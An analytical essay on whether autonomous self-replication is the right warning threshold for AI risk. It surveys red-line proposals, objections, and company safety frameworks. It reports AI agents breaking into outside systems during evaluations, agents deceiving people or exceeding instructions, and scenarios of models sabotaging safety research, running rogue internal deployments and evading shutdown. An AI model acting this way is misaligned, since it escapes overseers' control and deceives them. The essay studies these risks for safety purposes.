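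### A red line and a treaty

The political version of the view is older than Segerie's post. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list of red lines in Beijing at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first red line in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no AI system should be able to copy or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help. This covers both making exact copies and creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The other red lines concern power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deceiving developers or regulators.

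The scientists proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and that countries make access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the red lines. The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. A meeting in Venice that September discussed enforcement, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* repeated the demand that developers demonstrate this to their national authorities.

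Read literally, the Beijing line is much lower than Wijk's threshold. An agent that can copy a weight file and start a program has the ability the statement would forbid, even if it cannot earn money, hide or survive for any length of time. Models in several experiments have already done this when told to. The World Economic Forum (2025), which credits the Beijing statement with a similar idea, instead lists "engaging in unauthorized self-replication". This bans conduct, so a model that is able to replicate could still comply. A regulator can test for an ability before release, but by the time a model has broken a rule about conduct, there may already be copies to find. If replication is a point of no return, only a rule about ability comes early enough, and it would need a higher bar than the Beijing wording sets.

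Segerie wants a nonproliferation treaty, and thinks AI safety advocates should put it ahead of their other proposals. The post gives no terms for the treaty, but he is clearly concerned about models that anyone can download. He had also published an op-ed with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that called for red lines on systems able to replicate completely autonomously.

Open-weight models matter most here because publishing the weights removes several obstacles at once. An agent running on such a model doesn't need to steal the weights, no provider can cut it off, and anyone can train away the model's refusals. The developer also can't withdraw the model after publishing it, so it has to allow in advance for every improvement that others will ever make. A company that only sells access can test its model again when people find better tools for it, and withdraw it if the result is alarming.

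That requirement can easily become unreasonable. In the earlier five-stage example, the dangerous level was a failure rate of about 13% at each stage. If evaluators expected a model's failure rate to halve three times after release, even a model that always failed every stage would count as too dangerous to release. Under a strict version of the argument, almost no capable model could be published, and a treaty on those terms would be very hard to agree. A looser version would have to accept some risk of an irreversible mistake. Nuclear treaties are also an imperfect guide, because they control materials that are difficult to produce, while a treaty on weights would have to prevent the first release of a file that is very easy to copy.

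### Replication with human help

Another commenter on Segerie's post argued that replication for profit, with a human in charge, would come before autonomous replication. An agent that can earn enough to pay for its own computing power can probably earn a little more, and somebody will want to keep the difference. That person would start a company, rent more machines as profits grew, and let the agent learn from its results. Because setting up new machines is a chore, the agent would take over that too. The owner would still be able to shut down copies that malfunctioned. The commenter wrote that all the parts already existed separately and only needed combining.

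A small version of this already exists on the platform Spore.fun. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), Marvin Tong of the Phala Network built it as an experiment in AI evolution. Each agent has a cryptocurrency token. When the token's total value reaches a set level, the agent can "give birth" to two others, and the token's holders vote on the offspring's traits. Agents that perform poorly disappear. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes the agents as operating with limited direct human intervention. All three of Lewontin's conditions plausibly hold, but people speculating on the token's price do the selecting. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, these agents are domesticated, and their breeders reward whatever attracts buyers.

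The commenter thought owned agents would leave little room for unowned ones. Suppose an agent earns $5 an hour and costs $3 to run. Other companies will copy the business, lowering the price of the work or raising the price of computing power until hardly any profit remains. A runaway agent has to compete at the same prices while also paying for false identities, spare copies and frequent moves. If these add $1 an hour, it loses money on honest work. But this argument assumes the runaway agent pays for its computing power. Competition in the legal market does much less to stop an agent that runs on stolen machines or lives off fraud, so it might mainly push runaway agents towards crime.

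Human-assisted replication also makes the threshold less useful. ARC Evals' case for the threshold relied on people being able to stop any model that still needs them. A profitable agent may need its owner only to sign a contract or pass an identity check, and the owner has a financial reason not to stop it. Such an agent would fail a strict test of autonomy even while its copies multiplied. The Beijing line would not cover it either, since the owner has given both approval and assistance. The commenter considered such agents slightly less alarming than runaway ones because a company remains legally responsible for them, but more alarming in that there is no obvious moment to intervene.

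Some people may not even want to stay in charge of their agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a developer who wants to create self-replicating agents and release them deliberately. There are many degrees of supervision between that developer and an ordinary company, and an owner could move from one to another by doing a little less each month. To apply the amendment, evaluators would have to record which steps still need a person, how easily the agent could hire or persuade someone else to do them, and whether anyone is able and willing to switch it off. Whether anyone can and will switch it off depends on the owner and the law as well as the model, so a developer can't settle that by testing the model before release.

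## The objection that the line comes too early

An AI system that can keep itself running may still be very far from being able to take over. Richard Ngo argued this in his comments under Segerie's post, where he called ARA "just not a very compelling threat model". He gave four reasons:

- Runaway copies would live on the fringes of society, constantly fighting off people's efforts to find them and shut them down.
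- To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power.
- Once they were spending serious money, they would have to fool the police and get past the scrutiny that large operations attract.
- Companies would meanwhile be running millions of other models, possibly misaligned too, on much more sensitive work, including the development of better AI.

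Being hunted and exposed limits how many runaway AI models there can be, and a shortage of computing power limits how capable they can become. Even if they survived, they would be a fairly small part of the total danger, because most of it would come from authorised models.

Ngo made an exception for superintelligence, which could hide, improve itself and deceive the authorities all at once. He agreed that its replication would be terrible. His objection covers models of roughly human ability or slightly above it. He expected a wide gap between replication and the scenarios he took more seriously, because most people could buy computing power, whereas those scenarios involve expert or superhuman hacking. Another commenter replied that replication probably takes a decent software engineer. Ngo conceded the point but stood by his overall view.

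Ngo measured this gap in ability, but a developer preparing its precautions needs to know how long models will take to cross it. If they go from the level of a decent engineer to that of an expert hacker within a year or two, a line at the lower level would give about the right amount of warning, but if that takes fifteen years, the line would come too early.

### Constant pursuit

Ngo's picture of hunted copies depends on people choosing to hunt them. One commenter put the chance that people would respond very cautiously and shut down every autonomous AI at about 60%, and didn't think the arguments could justify more than about 70%. He knew of no law anywhere against an autonomous AI that otherwise obeyed the law. Removing such systems everywhere would require dozens of governments to cooperate, or some to launch cyberattacks abroad. If the agents behaved like small businesses, the public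 might not mind them.

Ngo answered that the response would depend heavily on scale. Agents that spent millions of dollars on computing power would in effect be large criminal organisations, and investigators would have many ways to detect them. This is a good answer to the worry about takeover, since a population of agents that nobody pursues is probably small or fairly harmless. It is less convincing for a population that obeys the law, draws no complaints and grows for years before anyone has a reason to act.

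Another commenter argued that roughly human-level agents could be difficult to eliminate even if the world made a concerted effort. They could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so that finding one would not expose the rest, and governments have struggled to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks organised in this way. However, he did not claim that the agents could get as much computing power as a well-funded company, or that these skills would enable them to take over. He also did not think people should concentrate on the threat of fairly dumb agents replicating their way to a massive disaster. His argument is the most detailed case for persistence in the thread, but it is consistent with most of Ngo's conclusion.

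### Less computing power than the companies

Runaway copies would have to keep improving because banks, cloud providers and police forces would be using the newest models to find weaknesses in their own systems and look for intruders. A copy that didn't keep up would become easier to catch with each new generation of models, even if it was hard to catch when it escaped.

This reasoning assumes that the companies keep developing AI. If governments paused development because models had become too dangerous, the pause would not stop runaway copies. A commenter who broadly agreed with Ngo still thought that a serious attempt to slow AI development might be about 20% less likely to work if powerful AI systems were in the wild. Ordinary AI projects are easier to track because they need human employees, and a runaway project might have none.

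Ngo replied that a world capable of pausing AI development could also throttle runaway agents. He compared this to the United States and China each fearing that the other would invent a weapon far more destructive than nuclear weapons. North Korea's weapons programme might worry them too, but it would fall further and further behind, and any agreement strong enough to stop the main race could also deal with North Korea. The comparison is more convincing about throttling agents than about eliminating them. Governments that had stopped the big companies from training new models could probably also keep runaway agents from assembling the thousands of processors needed to train their own. But they might not find every copy, and a pause lasting decades would give the remaining copies a long time to improve.

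The copies might also keep up without doing any research. One commenter asked why agents that were good at hacking wouldn't steal the leading companies' progress. More simply, they could switch to each new open-weight model as it comes out, and so stay a fairly constant distance behind the best models with almost no effort. This is a weakness in Ngo's argument, though anyone hunting the agents could use the same open-weight model and, if they could pay for access, a better one.

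Some harms don't require runaway agents to keep up. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 post about an experiment with AI worms on a test network, notes that the worms had no goal beyond copying themselves, but that a malicious person could easily add one, such as stealing money or attacking hospitals. A commenter under the post expected the damage to resemble that of ransomware, with major trouble for the victims and significant financial losses, but perhaps not much more than conventional attacks cause. Damage on that scale is a good reason for hospitals to improve their security, but a much weaker reason to treat replication as the level at which AI could cause a catastrophe.

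A surviving population could also help a later and more capable system by supplying it with hacked machines, money and false identities. This would matter most if the later system were almost able to take over without help, since a much stronger system could acquire these things for itself and a weaker one would fail even with them. The older copies would also need a reason to cooperate, which they might not have if they came from different developers or had different goals.

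### Growth and exposure

Ngo thought that the more work runaway agents did, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. He thought it would be hard to stop them from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from spending the proceeds on computing power. Unlike a human gang, which can spend its money on almost anything, a population of AI agents has to keep acquiring processors to grow.

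Agents that stole all their computing power would leave no purchases to trace. One of Ngo's critics suggested that a population with good enough hacking skills might control more computing power than the AI companies. That seems unlikely for models near human level. Processors that can run a large model are expensive and can be rented out for a lot of money, so their owners have good reason to notice when somebody else is using them. Most machines that nobody watches are too weak to run such a model. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) report an experiment that needed 15 cheap Android TV boxes to hold one small model.

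Agents therefore face a trade-off between staying hidden and running a capable model. This supports Ngo's view, but the trade-off becomes less severe as small models improve. Zhou and Freeman warned that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on household devices, and that people would struggle to shut down a population of them because it would have no central point to switch off. They also expected the population to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days.

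Anthropic's practical advice seems closer to Ngo's view than its warning does. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic recommended making devices harder to break into while preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay". A company would hardly plan for such a world if it thought permanent replicators meant the end of human control. Anthropic could accept Segerie's claim that the copies would be permanent without accepting that they would eventually take over.

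### Authorised models in better positions

A model inside an AI company starts with resources that an escaped copy would have to earn or steal, and it may also help train its successors. If a company's models are misaligned, the ones working on its most sensitive projects are therefore more worrying than one that has escaped.

An incident in 2026 fits this part of the argument. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test would be scored. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* reports that around 700 took part directly. As the post's author understood it, the agents had fixed budgets and stopped working when these ran out. They did not need to earn money or copy themselves, because OpenAI was already running a very large number of them.

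Ngo's comparison would fail if companies controlled their own models much better than society controlled escaped ones. A company can record what its agents do, restrict their access and switch them off, but it can't do any of this to a copy whose location nobody knows. If companies' controls were good enough, escaped models could become more dangerous than the ones inside companies, despite having fewer resources. The Hugging Face incident suggests that the controls were not yet that good.

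Another commenter compared Ngo's reasoning to ignoring a venomous snake bite because a hand grenade is about to kill you. The smaller danger remains even if someone deals with the larger one, so this is a fair reply to anyone who wants to ignore runaway copies. But Ngo's point was mostly about priorities, and safety researchers who spend a year on runaway copies can't spend that year on the models inside companies.

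### Security experts on the demonstrations of 2026

Several security and technology specialists reached similar conclusions after Palisade Research published its replication study in May 2026. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the agents had carried out a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). He thought criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks were a more realistic near-term danger than a model roaming the internet. He also thought replication was probably less urgent than ransomware, stolen passwords and attacks through software suppliers.

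Watkins's main practical reason was the size of the models. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic, and he did not think a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could currently replicate at all, given the hardware it needs. This is Ngo's argument about exposure applied to a single copy. It is weaker where nobody monitors the network and for small models like those Zhou and Freeman tested.

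Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, objected that the test environments were like "soft jelly". He still saw value in the research, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, but thought the outcome might look far less scary in a real network. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, however, warned that the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

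Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized Anthropic's October study more harshly, writing that the researchers had "engineered" their experiment to succeed. According to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026), Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that they had told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password.

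His complaint about the instruction to spread is weak, because a test of ability has to tell the model what to try. The missing password is a better objection, since breaking in is one of the main things a replicator would have to do. Zhou and Freeman themselves described their result as an upper bound on real-world success for this reason. They also ran the model that directed the copying on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes. Someone can still switch off a model that depends on a separate server by shutting down that server.

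O'Reilly and Kurtzer doubted that the models could replicate outside a laboratory, whereas Ngo doubted that it would matter very much if they could. Either problem can make the line come too early. If the test environments are too easy, evaluators can add passwords, monitoring and defenders who fight back. Better tests would not answer Ngo's objection, because even a model that passed a perfectly realistic replication test might be far from able to take over.

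Some critics also accepted that the results deserved attention. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described Palisade's agent as "a worm with a planner attached", but he told Live Science that the speed of improvement over the previous year was new. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took Anthropic's study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. An early line helps with that even if nothing dangerous has happened yet.

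### The price of an early line

A warning line is supposed to be early, and Barnes never claimed that a model able to replicate could take over. Ngo agreed that a model which can't replicate is mostly not dangerous, though he thought this was only because replication is such a low bar. He and the people who proposed the threshold therefore largely agree about models below the line, but they disagree about how a developer should treat a model that has just crossed it.

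If a developer treats any model that crosses the line as too dangerous to release, it can release fewer useful models, because customers and safety researchers want the same skills that a model needs to cross the line, such as managing servers and working for hours without help.

Withholding such models could also weaken the defences against runaway copies. Ngo is confident partly because he expects many stronger models to be used against them. If responsible companies withheld every model above the line, banks and hospitals would lose some of their best tools for finding security weaknesses, while criminals would keep using open-weight models from developers who ignored the line.

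Drawing the line too early could also waste effort on the wrong risk, and how much depends on which precautions the line triggers. Protecting the weights also keeps out human thieves, and monitoring can catch an agent that sabotages its own company, so both are useful even if runaway copies turn out to be only a nuisance. Segerie thought that requiring cloud providers to check their customers' identities was feasible in 2024 and would slow the first replicators a lot. Such checks would also inconvenience some criminals. An international system for hunting down stray copies would be harder to justify because it would have few other uses.

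Repeated alarms can also wear out people's trust in the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's directors think it equally likely that the threshold is well placed or far too early. If it is well placed, each model that crosses it has a 30% chance of causing serious harm within a year, and if it is far too early, the chance is 2%. After five models have crossed without causing harm, the directors should put the probability that the threshold is well placed at only about 16%:

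0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.98⁵) ≈ 0.16

The directors would be right to lose confidence on these assumptions, but the assumptions ignore the possibility that the company's precautions prevented the harm. If the precautions worked, the years without harm are little guide to where the line should be. The calculation also assumes that all five models were equally dangerous, when each was probably more capable than the one before. Five harmless models just above the line are weak evidence about a sixth far above it. After five false alarms, the directors may find this hard to believe, and they may have stopped reading the test results.

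Something like this may already be happening. A commenter under *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* complained that most people felt comfortable dismissing the security breaches of 2026 as marketing stunts or badly run tests because the breaches had caused no serious injuries or massive financial losses. This is one person's impression, but some reactions to Anthropic's study were similar. Announcing that a model has nearly crossed a line invites this kind of dismissal when the test left out passwords and defenders.

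Developers can reduce these drawbacks by responding more mildly when a model crosses the line. Wijk wanted a worrying score to prompt a closer investigation, and a few weeks of extra testing is a small burden if the model turns out to be harmless. Developers could then reserve more burdensome precautions for models that also show some of the abilities Ngo was worried about, such as expert hacking or the ability to subvert important institutions. This would keep most of the value of an early warning if the developer decides in advance which findings would lead it to hold a model back.

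## The objection that the line comes too late

Ngo thought the replication line came too early, partly because companies deploy their own models on sensitive work. The same reason can support the opposite objection. If those models are more worrying than runaway copies, one of them might cause a catastrophe, or make one much more likely, before it could survive outside the company. A company that waited for a model to pass a replication test would then take precautions too late.

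The commenter who argued in most detail that runaway agents would be hard to eliminate had written that a model without the hacking skills to avoid being shut down could hardly pose a threat. Someone replied that a company might give such a model great freedom internally with few controls. He conceded the point and narrowed his claim to agents operating on their own, though the person who replied didn't think the internal risk was all that bad.

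The table compares three routes to catastrophe with the parts of ARA.

| Part of ARA | Unauthorised activity inside the developer | Sabotage from an authorised role | AI research automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Hardware | Needed, but already on site | The developer provides it | The developer provides it |
| Getting the weights out | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
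| Running new copies | Needed | The developer runs them | The developer trains and runs the successor |
| Staying running | Needed, without the developer noticing | Only needs to keep its users' trust | Not needed |
| Adapting | Needed to last | Needed, mainly to avoid suspicion | Needed, mainly to deal with failed experiments |

### Unauthorised activity inside the developer

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested sorting possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment, meaning a model running without the safety measures its developer applies to authorised uses. His definition is broader than the one METR later adopted, since it also covers a stolen model that a criminal runs deliberately.

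In a catastrophe with a rogue deployment, something first goes wrong that lets the model run without the safety measures, and the model then does the damage. In a catastrophe without one, the safety measures are in place the whole time but fail to stop it.

Shlegeris argued that some of these steps are far harder than others. Amassing enough money, weapons or influence to matter globally is hard for anyone, so a model that was not wildly superhuman would need a great many actions to do it, and each would be another chance for safety measures to catch it. Starting an unmonitored copy could take very few actions if the model already worked on a computer that held its own weights. Shlegeris thought that even ten processors for an hour might allow the copy thousands of unrestricted actions, which it could use to look for a more lasting foothold.

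He suspected that rogue deployments inside the company might be a bigger problem than escaped copies. Limiting how much data leaves a data centre makes it difficult to smuggle out a huge weight file, but doesn't stop a copy that stays inside. The company does know where the data centre is, though, and can shut it down. An internal rogue deployment is therefore easier to start than a population of escaped copies but also easier to end, so it would have to do its damage or escape before anyone noticed.

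METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined how far AI agents had come along this route between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence to assess whether agents had the means and motive to start a rogue deployment, and an opportunity to succeed.

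On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes very uneven abilities. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They did much worse when tasks required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. The tests included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

The evidence on motive was mixed as well. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours suggests that an agent might seek extra computing power simply to help it complete its task. An agent could start a rogue deployment for that reason without any interest in taking over.

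As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many real cases of misbehaviour, but its quality varied and METR found weaknesses in it.

On this evidence, METR considered small rogue deployments plausible at all four companies. According to 80,000 Hours, such a deployment at Anthropic might have had enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. METR judged that agents could not have hidden a significant deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both judgements apply only if the company is already suspicious, so they are less reassuring about a small deployment that nobody is looking for.

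These agents were far from ARA. In one test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four attempts. So the ability to start a rogue deployment inside a company seems to have arrived before the ability to survive outside one, which supports the objection. However, only the first of Shlegeris's two steps had become feasible, and METR found little sign that agents could manage the second.

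### Sabotage from an authorised role

A model could also do serious harm without running any unauthorised copies. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (Hubinger, 2024) considers models that are roughly as capable as people and already transforming the economy, but not superintelligent. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher giving his own views, expects most of the direct risk of takeover to come from stronger models. But he thinks people looking back on a takeover might find that things had gone wrong earlier, around the time AI systems began doing most AI safety research.

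In the first of his two scenarios, a company uses a model to run safety experiments, some of which test that same model. Training has given the model a goal that nobody intended, and the model skews the experiments so that the company won't discover the goal and remove it from later models. Staff notice some of the errors but dismiss them because the model has always made occasional mistakes. In the second scenario, the US government uses a model as a virtual co-worker, and the model passes secrets to China.

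According to Hubinger, such a model would need to understand its own situation, make a good plan, follow it consistently across many separate copies, and avoid arousing suspicion. It wouldn't have to earn money, rent a server or install anything, and the company itself starts all the copies. Staying undetected is the main skill that sabotage shares with ARA.

Shlegeris thought that catastrophes without a rogue deployment would usually take many actions, giving the company many chances to notice. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the company has a 1% chance of catching each harmful action, independently of the others. It would miss a 500-action plan about 0.7% of the time, but a ten-action plan about 90% of the time. The most persuasive short plan Shlegeris had heard of was to sabotage a successor's training. One of his readers built on this, objecting that an early model could corrupt its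 successor's training or testing and leave the hard work of taking over to that successor. Another reader doubted the independence assumption, because whatever hides one harmful action may hide the rest.

A commenter under Hubinger's post disagreed, and thought a saboteur was more likely to get caught and alert everybody than to succeed at the first attempt. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, makes a similar argument about targeted sabotage of safety research. It argues that catching even a small share of the attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for the others and could reverse most of the harm if they found it reasonably quickly.

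Sabotage through slightly poor work across many tasks is harder to tell from honest error. Anthropic's main protection was that people still checked the model's output. On any project that was a staff member's main priority, the company thought the model was unlikely to cause fundamentally wrong conclusions or make an experiment take more than four times as long. A fourfold delay to safety research would still matter a good deal if other research kept its pace. Anthropic also expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and people have less reason to check them, which is the period Hubinger is worried about.

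The same document's ranking of the dangers favours the objection. Of the six pathways to harm it considers, only "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" requires the model to survive outside the company. Anthropic judged that this pathway had low potential for major or irreversible harm compared with most of the others. It even suggested that the benefit of catching the model in the act might outweigh the damage from its escape. An earlier Anthropic report, which METR (2026) reviewed in March, had eight pathways, including sabotage inside major governments and other AI developers. These rankings apply to particular models, however. Anthropic thought that sustaining itself while avoiding detection was near or beyond the limit of what Mythos Preview could do. An escape by a model that could do this easily might be much more serious.

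### AI research automation

The third route opens if AI systems can do most of the work of developing better ones. Competition would then give companies a strong reason to let them, and progress may speed up so much that a far more capable successor arrives before anyone is ready for it. The company pays for the research, owns the processors and switches the successor on deliberately, so this route doesn't require the current model to do anything wrong.

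Suppose a company tests its models for replication every six months, and that at the usual pace of progress, models would take two years to go from being able to replicate to being able to take over. The company would then have about four rounds of tests to react. If automated research made progress eight times as fast, the same improvement would take three months and could fall entirely between two tests. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a threshold that gives ample warning today could give none later, even if replication still came first.

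It is doubtful whether autonomous replication would come before automated AI research. Barnes expected in 2023 that it would, but agents have since become strongest at work that a computer can easily check, such as making a program run faster, and a lot of AI development is like this. However, choosing which research to pursue takes more of the judgement that METR found agents lacked, so fully automated research may be further off than their success on engineering tasks suggests.

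In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, was still much worse at AI research than its human engineers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that by August the company had a somewhat more capable model that it intended to use only internally. A company can therefore use its best model for research without ever selling it. According to 80,000 Hours, the transparency laws in California, New York and the EU cover a model only once the public can buy access to it.

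Of the three routes, this one most strongly supports the objection that the line comes too late. The other two need a model that deceives its developer without being caught, whereas a perfectly obedient model could speed up research. This would end in catastrophe only if the successor were misaligned or in the wrong hands and the company pressed on without taking the time to test it properly, as companies racing one another might well do.

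### Testing after escape is possible

Even someone who regards runaway copies as the main danger can object that the test comes too late. A model that passes a full test of ARA could already survive outside the developer's systems, and if security there were weak, it could have left before the test gave any warning.

The problem is worse if the developer tests a model just before releasing it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that staff may have been using the model for some time by then, and that the model could have tried to sabotage research or copy its own weights during that period, or even during training. Even withdrawing the model would not stop someone from stealing its weights.

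Testing can cause incidents. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Anthropic discovered it only months later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) lists this among four such cases.

Testing a model before staff use it widely helps but can miss important behaviour. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, because long runs on networked computers were hard to reproduce in 24 hours. The institute concludes that companies still need to test beforehand but should rely mainly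 on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether the model may continue.

### Earlier triggers and additional thresholds

People who favour the ARA threshold have a good answer to this objection, which is to act on a score well below the one that worries them. They can also attach precautions to component skills like those UK AISI tests in *RepliBench*. For example, a developer could strengthen its security when a model learned to install and run a copy, without waiting until it could also pay for one. METR recommends forecasting what a model will be able to do before training it, and testing it for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely, if not sooner. If research speeds up, the developer has to test more often to get the same warning.

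An earlier trigger helps much less against the three routes inside the company. It works when a model has to master the easier tasks before it becomes dangerous. A model that could corrupt safety research but was very bad at running a business might never trigger it. The developer could keep lowering the threshold until almost any capable agent crossed it, but the threshold would then have all the drawbacks of an early one and still not measure the relevant abilities.

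The better reply is that ARA should be one threshold among several. Barnes never proposed it as the only one, and some companies now have a separate threshold for research automation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This has the same form as the argument that a model can't replicate, but it is better suited to sabotage because the saboteur in Hubinger's scenarios would need such capabilities.

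Sabotage is much harder to test for than replication. Hubinger sketched a war game in which a misaligned model tries to get itself, or a later model with similar goals, past a simulated company's safety checks. One copy writes a plan and the others carry it out, communicating with each other only if they can find a covert way. An umpire decides whether the company would have been deceived. Hubinger would set the difficulty so that most unprepared human teams lose but some well-prepared ones win. He did not think anyone could realistically build this test soon, whereas ARC Evals was already testing for replication in 2023.

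A sabotage threshold could also be expensive to obey. Under Hubinger's draft policy, staff could not use a model that crossed it for everyday work until the company had made a strong safety case. This would have to show that the model was aligned, that it couldn't manipulate an important organisation even if misaligned, or that staff would find out if it did. One commenter called the restrictions "wildly unaffordable", then withdrew the criticism when another pointed out that a safety case would lift them. The second commenter still expected that it would at some point become unaffordable to show a very low risk of takeover, perhaps 0.25% over the model's lifetime.

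Outsiders also find it harder to check what happens inside a company. METR could publish its *Frontier Risk Report* without the companies' approval, but each company could redact private information about itself or quietly withdraw before approving its release. METR acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review, though it made no redactions. Anyone with suitable access to a model can test whether it can replicate, which is a good reason to keep the ARA threshold even if the greater danger is inside the company.

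ARA tests may also be more informative about sabotage than the objection implies. The weaknesses that METR found in stealth and strategic judgement would hinder both a runaway copy and a saboteur, so a model that fails replication tests because of them is probably not yet a very good saboteur. That inference doesn't hold if the model fails only because it can't open a bank account. The tests are least informative about research automation, because a model can contribute a great deal to research without stealth or much strategy. A developer that already has an ARA threshold and can add only one more should therefore probably add one for research automation.

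## How AI companies adopted the threshold and then moved away from it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of capability to precautions. Between September 2023 and May 2024, all three published a threshold for replication in their frameworks. By April 2025, all three had a threshold for research automation, and none still had a replication threshold that would by itself require stronger precautions. The frameworks are mostly voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own at any time.

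### Anthropic's 50% trigger

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, seven weeks after ARC Evals released its report on replication. In the announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its help, particularly with the tests of autonomous capabilities. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people build biological weapons, or if it showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability".

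Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate on a set of tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The bar was lower than it sounds. A model passed a task if it succeeded in any one of ten tries, because Anthropic thought a model that succeeded 10% of the time could probably be improved quite easily. If the tries are independent, a model with only a 6.7% chance on each will succeed at least once in ten about half the time:

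1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

So a model could set off the trigger while failing 93% of its attempts. Anthropic also counted any ability that someone could add for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. That included abilities gained through better prompts and tools, or by removing the model's refusals, which someone who stole the model could do cheaply.

Because the ability was defined by the test, a capable model that failed because of poor testing would be below the threshold by definition. Anthropic partly guarded against this by promising to use the best methods it knew for drawing out a model's abilities and to have a person read the records of failed attempts.

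If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights, and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. If that security wasn't ready, the company had to pause training while it worked out whether the model was really dangerous or the test was too strict. It also had to define ASL-4, and the warning signs for it, before training an ASL-3 model any further. If Anthropic found that a model had gone well past the threshold during training, it would lock down the weights immediately, and its executives would consider deleting them. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

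Anthropic also planned a safety margin. It would test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power, and it aimed to set the trigger a factor of six below the level it was worried about. A model that narrowly missed the trigger at one test could therefore have about four times as much effective compute by the next test and still be below the dangerous level.

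Anthropic described a model just over the threshold as "unlikely to be able to persist in the real world" and unlikely to get past even simple security. The extra protection was mainly meant to stop people from stealing the model for misuse, though Anthropic also saw a small risk that later improvements would let a stolen copy survive and spread. It guessed that ASL-4 would include models that could clearly replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, unless people made a focused effort to stop them. A system that could survive even concerted resistance might belong at a higher level. Anthropic thus had three grades of replication in mind in 2023, but it only ever defined the lowest.

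### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2023) announced in October, shortly before an AI safety summit in the UK, that it was developing a Preparedness Framework, and published a trial version in December. OpenAI would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and "model autonomy". A model would be rated critical for autonomy if it could survive and replicate profitably "in the wild" with minimal human instruction, get past the security then in use and copy itself elsewhere, or carry out AI research with no human help.

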